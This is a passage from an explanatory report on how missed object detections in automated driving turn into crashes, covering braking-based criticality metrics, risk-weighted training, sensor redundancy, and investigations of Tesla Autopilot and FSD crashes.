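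The comparison between the two imaginary classifiers also leaves out cars that the camera detects but reports in the wrong place. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) used a driving simulator to search for small perception errors that cause crashes. In one left turn across oncoming traffic, a single missed detection out of 390, combined with position errors averaging 6 cm, was enough to cause a crash. The perception output for that drive had a nuScenes detection score of 0.98 out of 1.

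The researchers built these errors deliberately, and slight random changes often prevented the crash. The example shows that a collision can happen despite a high detection score, but it does not show how often this happens on the road.

### Near and distant misses

Researchers disagree about whether missing a distant car matters. Salay and colleagues write that a miss close to the vehicle may be hazardous, while one far away may be benign, and they define an example category for misses within 20 m. In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, a paper from the chip maker Intel, Weast (2020) goes further, arguing that a miss should count as a failure only if it could affect safety. Missing an object 50 m off the side of the road, for instance, would not count.

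A limit of 20 m makes sense at the city speed of 40 km/h that Salay and colleagues studied, since a car braking at 7 m/s² stops in about 14 m. At 110 km/h, the vehicle needs 82 m to stop, yet the same limit would count every miss between 20 and 82 m as benign. Neither paper rules out a limit that changes with speed. The disagreement largely disappears if researchers measure how much room a miss leaves for braking instead of how far away the missed car is.

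*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* does this with a score called the Maximum Deceleration Rate. It is the hardest braking that the vehicle would need at any moment during the miss to avoid the object. For a stopped car at distance d, a speed v and a reaction time t, the stopping formula gives

required deceleration = v² / (2(d − v × t))

Take two missed cars, both stationary, and a reaction time of half a second:

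| | Near miss | Distant miss |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 30 km/h | 110 km/h |
| Distance | 20 m | 80 m |
| Time to collision | 2.4 s | 2.6 s |
| Required deceleration | 2.2 m/s² | 7.2 m/s² |

The distant miss is more serious because stopping for that car already requires slightly more than the 7 m/s² of deceleration assumed for a dry road, while gentle braking is still enough for the near car. If both misses last another half second, the required deceleration rises to 3.0 m/s² for the near car and 9.4 m/s² for the distant one.

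Time to collision, which is distance divided by closing speed, makes the two misses look almost equally urgent because it doesn't account for the longer time a faster vehicle needs to stop. *EPSM* (2025) combines time to collision with the severity of the crash that a miss could cause, which would separate the two cases. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses a yes-or-no rule that marks a missed object as safety-critical if it is closer than the safe distance defined by the RSS safety model. With the simpler stopping distances used here (9 m and 82 m), such a rule would mark only the more distant miss as safety-critical.

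A yes-or-no rule is easy to apply but treats a miss 1 m inside the limit the same as one 50 m inside it. Required deceleration distinguishes between them, although it becomes infinite when the remaining distance is no longer than the reaction distance. Both measures depend on assumptions about the brakes and the road, so a miss that is harmless for one vehicle can be dangerous for another.

Distance and speed along the road aren't always enough to tell whether a missed detection will lead to a collision, because the manoeuvre matters too. Salay and colleagues describe a stationary vehicle that fails to detect an oncoming car while waiting to turn left. The vehicle's stopping distance is zero, but if the turn takes four seconds and the oncoming car is travelling at 60 km/h, a miss at 60 m can lead to a crash, because the car covers 67 m in that time.

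### From misses to a crash rate

How much a type of miss contributes to crashes also depends on how often it happens in a situation where it matters. Salay and colleagues break the risk down into three factors:

crash risk = chance of the situation × chance of enough misses in it × chance that those misses cause a crash

They assumed that their lidar-based vehicle approaches a stopped car once every 500 m and crashes whenever the detector misses the car in at least 14 frames. Combining their estimates for crowded and uncrowded scenes gives a risk of about 1 in 10,000 per approach, or one crash in roughly 5,000 km. They intended this as a cautious upper limit, but it relies on misses being independent from frame to frame, an assumption questioned in the previous section.

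Crowded scenes account for 89% of that risk, although they make up only 3.5% of the images. The detector missed the car ahead in 4.5% of crowded frames, slightly less often than in uncrowded ones, but the small sample of crowded frames required a larger margin for error, which raised the risk estimate. Collecting more images of crowded scenes could therefore lower the estimate considerably without any change to the detector.

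A safety measure can also leave out missed cars. Xu, Blanchet and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Reliability of Object Detection Algorithms for Automated Driving Perception Tasks*, compared three detectors that estimate distance from a single camera image. They calculated how likely a vehicle would be to crash if it relied on each detector's distances in KITTI images. In their score, they penalised underestimating the danger, which can cause a crash, more heavily than overestimating it, which may only cause unnecessary braking.

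M3D-RPN did best on the part of the score that reflects underestimated danger, followed by D4LCN and Kinematic, whereas the KITTI leaderboard ranked Kinematic first. However, the calculation pairs each true distance with a predicted one, so it includes only cars that the detector found. A detector that missed every difficult car could therefore look safer than one that found them but misjudged their distance.

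A safety score should also predict crashes better than an ordinary score does. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) proposes a score based on simple constraints on three-dimensional boxes and checks it against the collision rate in closed-loop simulation. The score addresses another weakness of IoU. A box can count as correct under IoU even if it doesn't reach the side of a nearby car that is closest to the ego vehicle, which then has less room than the box indicates.

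### Training on the misses that matter

Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between a missed car that the vehicle is about to hit and one that is driving away. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, changed this for a camera system that detects other aircraft. For each situation, they calculated

weight = risk if the aircraft is missed − risk if it is detected

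and generated more training images of situations with a high weight. The weight is highest when there is just enough time to avoid a collision. It is low when the other aircraft poses no threat, and also when a collision is unavoidable, because a detection would no longer help.

They also changed the loss, the error score that training tries to reduce. If the network gives an aircraft a confidence of p, the added penalty is proportional to

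p × risk if detected + (1 − p) × risk if missed

so raising the confidence lowers the penalty most where a miss would be most dangerous.

The researchers tested the resulting detectors in 1,000 simulated encounters that would all have ended in a near mid-air collision if neither aircraft had taken action. They defined a near mid-air collision as two aircraft coming within 50 m vertically and 100 m horizontally of each other. Training with extra high-risk images alone led to 33% fewer near collisions than training on evenly distributed images. Adding the new loss brought the reduction to 37%. The loss helped only slightly on its own, so most of the gain came from the choice of training images.

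This result is encouraging, but it does not show that missed cars would become 37% less dangerous. The encounters involved two aircraft flying in straight lines, whereas a road scene may contain dozens of vehicles that hide one another. The risk calculation also assumes that the chance of a miss depends only on the current situation, so it does not account for a tracker or for a detector that keeps missing the same unusual object.

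On a motorway, the weighting would favour images of stopped cars at about the stopping distance, which is 82 m at 110 km/h. Earlier driving datasets have few three-dimensional labels in that range. But which images the weighting favours depends on how one defines risk. Suppose a vehicle at this speed detects a stopped car half a second late. If it would otherwise have detected the car at 82 m, the delay turns a safe stop into a crash at 53 km/h. If it would have detected the car at 31 m, the delay raises the impact speed from 96 to 110 km/h.

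Counting crashes gives weight only to the first case, while counting crash energy weights both cases equally, because each delay leaves the vehicle 15 m less to brake. A developer who counts only crashes would therefore do little to train the detector on cars that the vehicle can no longer avoid, although braking earlier would make those crashes less severe.

The recent driving work described above focuses on measuring risk. A test of risk-driven training on roads would need to compare collisions, not just detection scores, between two detectors trained on the same number of images.

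### Can another sensor cover a camera miss?

Most automated vehicles carry several sensors, so another sensor may detect a car that the camera misses. Radar doesn't depend on daylight, and lidar provides its own light. In the braking study, Inception-v3's miss at 4.9 m didn't matter because of the radar. Weast argues that a vehicle should have two separate perception systems, one using only cameras and the other using radar and lidar, each sufficient for safe driving on its own.

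Suppose each system has a dangerous failure once in 10,000 hours of driving. If the failures are independent, the chance that both systems fail in the same hour is

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 100 million

A fleet of test vehicles can feasibly demonstrate a rate of one failure in 10,000 hours, but not one in 100 million hours for a single system, so separate systems are attractive to developers.

The weakness of the argument is its assumption that the two systems fail independently. Suppose the second system also fails in just 1% of the hours in which the camera system fails. The chance of a joint failure is then 1/10,000 × 1/100, or one in a million, which is 100 times as high as it would be if the failures were independent. Testing each system separately would not reveal this dependence, and joint failures would still be too rare to measure directly on the road.

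Some causes can affect both the camera and a second sensor. A truck can hide a stopped car from the camera and the lidar. A black car is hard for a camera to see at night, and its paint absorbs the lidar's laser light. A distant car is small in the image and produces sparse radar returns. Redundancy helps more with darkness and glare, because they affect the camera much more than the radar.

The benefit also depends on how the vehicle combines the sensors. Suppose two sensors each miss a car in 10% of frames and raise a false alarm in 5%, independently of each other:

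| Rule for braking | Car missed | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor reports a car | 1% | 9.8% |
| Both sensors report a car | 19% | 0.3% |

Braking only when both sensors agree nearly eliminates false alarms, but the vehicle misses more cars than it would with one sensor, because it discards every detection that only one of them makes. CenterFusion, described earlier, has a similar limitation because it can't use radar returns to add a car that its camera part has missed.

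Many systems feed all sensor data into one network, which can learn how to weigh the signals instead of following a fixed rule. Weast objects that such a network depends on every one of its sensors. If it has learned to rely on the camera and radar together, mud on the camera lens can also impair its use of the radar. Two separate systems avoid this problem, but the vehicle still has to decide whether to brake when only one of them reports a car.

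## What do crashes and tests of vehicles on the market show?

The 2015 Tesla Model S braked automatically only when its camera and radar both detected an obstacle. On 7 May 2016, one of these cars hit the side of a truck turning left across a highway near Williston, Florida. The driver had been using Autopilot, Tesla's system for keeping a car in its lane at a set speed and a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The car was travelling at 74 mph (119 km/h), and neither the driver nor the system had braked. It went under the trailer, which tore off its roof, and the driver died.

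Two US agencies investigated this crash. Their findings suggest that the system would probably have failed to brake for a crossing truck in any light, although people often describe the crash as a camera failing to tell a white truck from a bright sky.

### The white trailer and the bright sky

The detail about the bright sky comes from Tesla, which wrote that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed "the white side of the tractor trailer against a brightly lit sky" (quoted in FOX 13 Seattle's *Tesla confirms first 'Autopilot' death after Model S slams into tractor trailer*). DW's *Tesla admits first self-driving auto fatality* (2016) and a report by WRAL TechWire both turned this into the more specific claim that the camera had failed to distinguish the trailer from the sky.

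The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the official accident report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*, in 2017. It found that the weather was clear, the road was dry and the sun was high behind the car. A witness who was driving behind the truck said that glare was not a problem.

The sun was therefore not shining into a forward-facing lens. It could still have lit the side of the trailer that faced the car, and a pale trailer against a pale sky has low contrast even without glare. Tesla may well have described the view correctly, but nobody can check, because the images investigators recovered from the car's memory card came from an earlier, unrelated event.

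The NTSB instead attributed the failure to the system's design, concluding that it "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck" crossing the car's path. The NTSB did not mention the sky or the colour of the trailer in any of its 13 findings.

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explained in *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) that the camera's processing chip recognised vehicles using a large collection of pictures of their rear ends, so the side of a trailer was not a "true" target. The radar was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the Tesla, and the truck was crossing its path. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, gave another possible reason in a message reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Tesla Autopilot death*: the radar ignores anything that looks like an overhead road sign, so that the car does not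 brake for signs.

| | Reported in 2016 | Established by investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Light | White trailer against a bright sky | Clear day, sun high and behind the car, no glare according to a witness |
| Camera | Could not distinguish the trailer from the sky | Not designed to recognise the side of a trailer; no images of the crash |
| Radar | Ignores what looks like an overhead sign | Designed for vehicles moving in the same direction |

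Distance and size are unlikely explanations too. With the half-second delay and the braking of 7 m/s² assumed earlier, a car needs about 95 m to stop from 74 mph. Seen from the side at that distance, the truck, which was nearly 22 m long, would span about 165 pixels in a KITTI image, far more than the rear of a car. NHTSA calculated that the driver should have been able to see the truck for at least seven seconds before the impact, during which the car covered about 230 m. That left about four seconds, or 40 frames at 10 frames per second, to detect the truck in time to stop, although it may not have been blocking the lane for all of that time.

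The car's log supports the explanation based on design. Autopilot's cruise control had detected a vehicle ahead seven times during the trip, so the sensors could evidently detect the kind of vehicle they were meant to. The cruise control detected none in the 95 seconds before the crash.

The driver was supposed to watch the road, so a miss of this kind need not have been fatal. The NTSB named two probable causes: the truck driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and detected the Tesla driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds in that time. The NTSB also criticised the design for permitting such long periods of inattention.

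Tesla's manual told drivers to use the steering function only on highways and limited-access roads, where there is no crossing traffic. But the software allowed it on roads like the one near Williston, which has intersections and driveways. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla shortened the time drivers could keep their hands off the wheel before a warning, but in 2017 they could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings. In 2019, another driver died in Delray Beach, Florida, when his car, with Autopilot engaged, hit a semitrailer, as the NTSB reported in *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*.

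### Emergency braking on a test track

Shortly after the Williston crash, NHTSA tested the automatic emergency braking (AEB) of a 2015 Tesla Model S and a 2015 Mercedes C300 on a track. It used three rear-end scenarios, in which the vehicle ahead was stationary, moving more slowly or braking. It ran each with a person driving, with adaptive cruise control, and with cruise control and automatic steering together. It also tested two scenarios with crossing traffic, using a realistic artificial vehicle. In one, the artificial vehicle crossed the car's path from the side, and in the other, the two paths crossed because of a left turn.

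Both cars avoided a collision in most of the rear-end scenarios, but neither responded effectively to the crossing vehicle. The cars came from different manufacturers and failed in the same way without a white trailer or, as far as NHTSA reports, any unusual light. This is the best evidence that the bright sky does not fully explain the crash.

The failure did not surprise the industry. NHTSA cites a joint project with carmakers, completed in 2011, that developed test methods for emergency braking. The project validated its rear-end tests but not its crossing-traffic tests, because no system could respond reliably in the latter. The target was in view only briefly, and systems usually recognised it very late or not at all. Carmakers also had to consider false alarms, since a car that brakes for every vehicle approaching from the side would often brake for one that is about to stop. When NHTSA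 asked a dozen manufacturers and several suppliers in 2016, none said that its AEB was designed to brake for crossing vehicles.

A camera-based detector is only one part of such a system, so a failed track test does not prove that the detector missed the target. The Tesla would fail to brake if its camera detected the target but its radar did not. A car can also detect a crossing vehicle and not brake if its software does not predict that their paths will meet.

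A successful stop is more informative because it sets a lower limit on the distance at which the whole system detected the target. Under the same assumptions, that limit is 21 m at 50 km/h and 46 m at 80 km/h.

If one car detects a stationary vehicle from 25 m away and another from 80 m, both pass the test at 50 km/h, but only the second passes at 80 km/h. Repeating the test at rising speeds therefore measures how far ahead a system can detect a car, even if the manufacturer reveals nothing about its detector. Repeating it at night would show how much darkness shortens that distance. This works only if the car stops completely, because a car that slows down but still hits the target may have detected it from less than its stopping distance.

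NHTSA describes its results by scenario, not by speed or lighting, so they don't include such distances. However, the cruise control generally braked hard enough to avoid a collision without needing the emergency system. Cruise control normally brakes more gently than an emergency system, so it has to start earlier. Both cars must therefore have detected the vehicle ahead with some distance to spare.

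Two cars from 2015 are weak evidence about the cars on sale today. The success of AEB in rear-end tests had already shaped policy by then. In March 2016, 20 manufacturers representing 99% of the US new-car market voluntarily promised to fit AEB to virtually all cars and light trucks of up to 8,500 pounds (3.9 tonnes) by September 2022, and to slightly heavier trucks by September 2025. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, estimated that systems meeting this commitment would reduce rear-end crashes by 40% and prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries by 2025. The estimate covered only rear-end crashes, which excludes the type that happened in Williston.

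### Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

In 2021, Tesla began removing radar from its driver-assistance system and relying on cameras alone. Its more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers, accelerates and brakes by itself, but the driver must supervise it. On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into FSD crashes in poor visibility. ABC News' *US to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed* reports that the investigation followed four crashes in which Teslas had encountered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian.

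| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation covering about 2.4 million vehicles |
| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA upgrades it to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles |
| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla a detailed request for information |
| 6 August 2026 | NHTSA extends the deadline for part of the answer from 12 August to 23 September |

An engineering analysis is often the last step before a recall, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. The extension appears in a notice by NHTSA (2026). Apparently, there had been no recall by early autumn 2026 and the investigation was still open.

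By the time NHTSA upgraded its investigation, it had counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury. It reported its findings in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage of the investigation. The agency names glare and airborne obscurants, such as fog and dust, but does not say how many crashes involved each.

Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, and NHTSA writes that in each of these FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path". This is rare official evidence that a camera-based system on public roads failed to detect the vehicle ahead before a crash. But NHTSA doesn't state how many additional crashes there were or whether it counts them among the nine. It also groups together two different failures. A system that loses track of a vehicle has detected it at least once, perhaps from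 far enough away to stop, while a system that never detects the vehicle can't brake for it at any speed.

#### A camera that does not notice its own limits

The investigation is mainly about software that Tesla added when it moved to cameras alone, which is supposed to detect when the camera's view has deteriorated and warn the driver. Such software could warn drivers in some cases where the system misses a car, because it can in principle detect that a picture is washed out or hazy, whether or not there is a car in it.

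According to NHTSA, the safeguard did not work in the crashes the agency reviewed. The system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. At 110 km/h, a car is about 31 m from an obstacle one second before impact, so a driver who is warned then and takes a second to react will hit the obstacle without braking.

Tesla told NHTSA that it had improved the software. It began work on the update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal November 2023 crash to the agency. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This implies that the update would have made no difference in the other six, and the three might still have happened with it.

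In the document that opened the second stage, NHTSA extended its concern to the updated software. The agency did not yet know when Tesla had installed the update or in which vehicles. It planned to examine six more incidents that might be related.

In April 2025, Tesla also claimed that a method it calls "direct photon counting" eliminates the loss of performance that glare causes. If this means that the network receives the sensor's raw values, the method is still limited by what the sensor can record, and fog or dust can still obscure the camera's view.

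In July 2026, the agency sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which formally began its questioning in the second stage. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) reports that the request has 24 parts, including a demand for an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". The document's title alone does not prove that radar would have prevented any of the crashes. Neither document from March 2026 compares crash rates for vehicles with and without radar.

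Tesla keeps changing the system while the investigation continues. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reports that Tesla began releasing a new version to selected customers in November 2026, and that it claims "25x better handling of safety critical cases". By the time regulators have analysed a set of crashes, many vehicles on the road may run different software, and results for one version do not automatically apply to the next.

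### Why it is hard to find the miss in a crash report

In the Williston case, Tesla gave the NTSB data on 53 variables from the 42 hours before the crash. Typical entries in the car's log include its speed, its steering angle and the distance to the vehicle ahead. They do not include the boxes and scores that a detector produces for each image. The entry "no vehicle ahead" could therefore result from any of three failures, each of which would need a different remedy: the camera's network had no candidate box on the truck, it gave the box too low a score, or it found the truck and the software discarded the detection because the radar disagreed.

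No commercial tool could read the Tesla's log, so the NTSB had to rely on the manufacturer to retrieve and interpret the data. The NTSB recommended a standard set of data that investigators could read themselves.

Outsiders have even less information. Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* counted 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the FSD investigation and found that nearly all were either completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two US crashes in which Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla also redacted the reasons from its reports on these crashes. As far as anyone can tell, neither crash involved a missed car, but the public couldn't rule that out from the reports.

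Some crashes may be missing from the count. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all relevant crashes, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. According to a letter from Senator Markey's office, a severe crash can also destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla, in which case the automatic reporting system receives nothing. If so, the worst crashes are among the most likely to go unrecorded.

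### Near misses and unknown exposure

Most dangerous misses probably never become crashes, because the driver brakes. If an attentive driver steps in 99 times out of 100, there are 100 dangerous misses for every crash, and 99 of them leave no crash report. If drivers are more attentive in fog than in sunshine, the number of crashes in fog will look low even if the detector misses more cars there. Crash counts therefore depend on both how well people supervise the system and how well it detects vehicles.

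The counts also lack a denominator, the same problem as in the error tables of Dreossi and colleagues. NHTSA selected the nine FSD crashes because visibility was poor, so they cannot show that poor visibility makes a crash more likely. That would require the number of crashes in clear conditions and the distance driven in both. As an invented example, suppose that a system has 9 crashes in poor visibility and 90 in clear conditions:

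| Share of distance driven in poor visibility | Crash rate in poor visibility, compared with clear conditions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 times as high |
| 9% | About the same |
| 20% | 0.4 times as high |

The same 99 crashes are consistent with poor visibility being very dangerous, harmless or even protective. For the same reason, the FSD investigation does not show whether bright scenes are worse than dark ones. Optics and the experiments described earlier give good reason to think that glare and fog impair detection, but the crash count adds little to that evidence.

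A crash rate based on few crashes is uncertain even when the total distance is known. After the Williston crash, DW reported that Tesla called it the first known death in 130 million miles driven on Autopilot, a better record than the average for human drivers. With a single death, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about one death in 23 million miles to one in 5 billion. The rate also depends on both Autopilot and the people supervising it, who may have used it mostly on easy roads.

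In 2017 the NTSB asked NHTSA to require manufacturers to report crashes, other incidents and the distance driven with automated vehicle control systems switched on. The distance driven is not enough on its own to work out how often a vehicle approached a stopped car at dusk, or how far away the car was when the detector found it. Manufacturers could fill this gap by also recording approaches that end safely, including the speed, the light and the distance at which the system first detected the car ahead.
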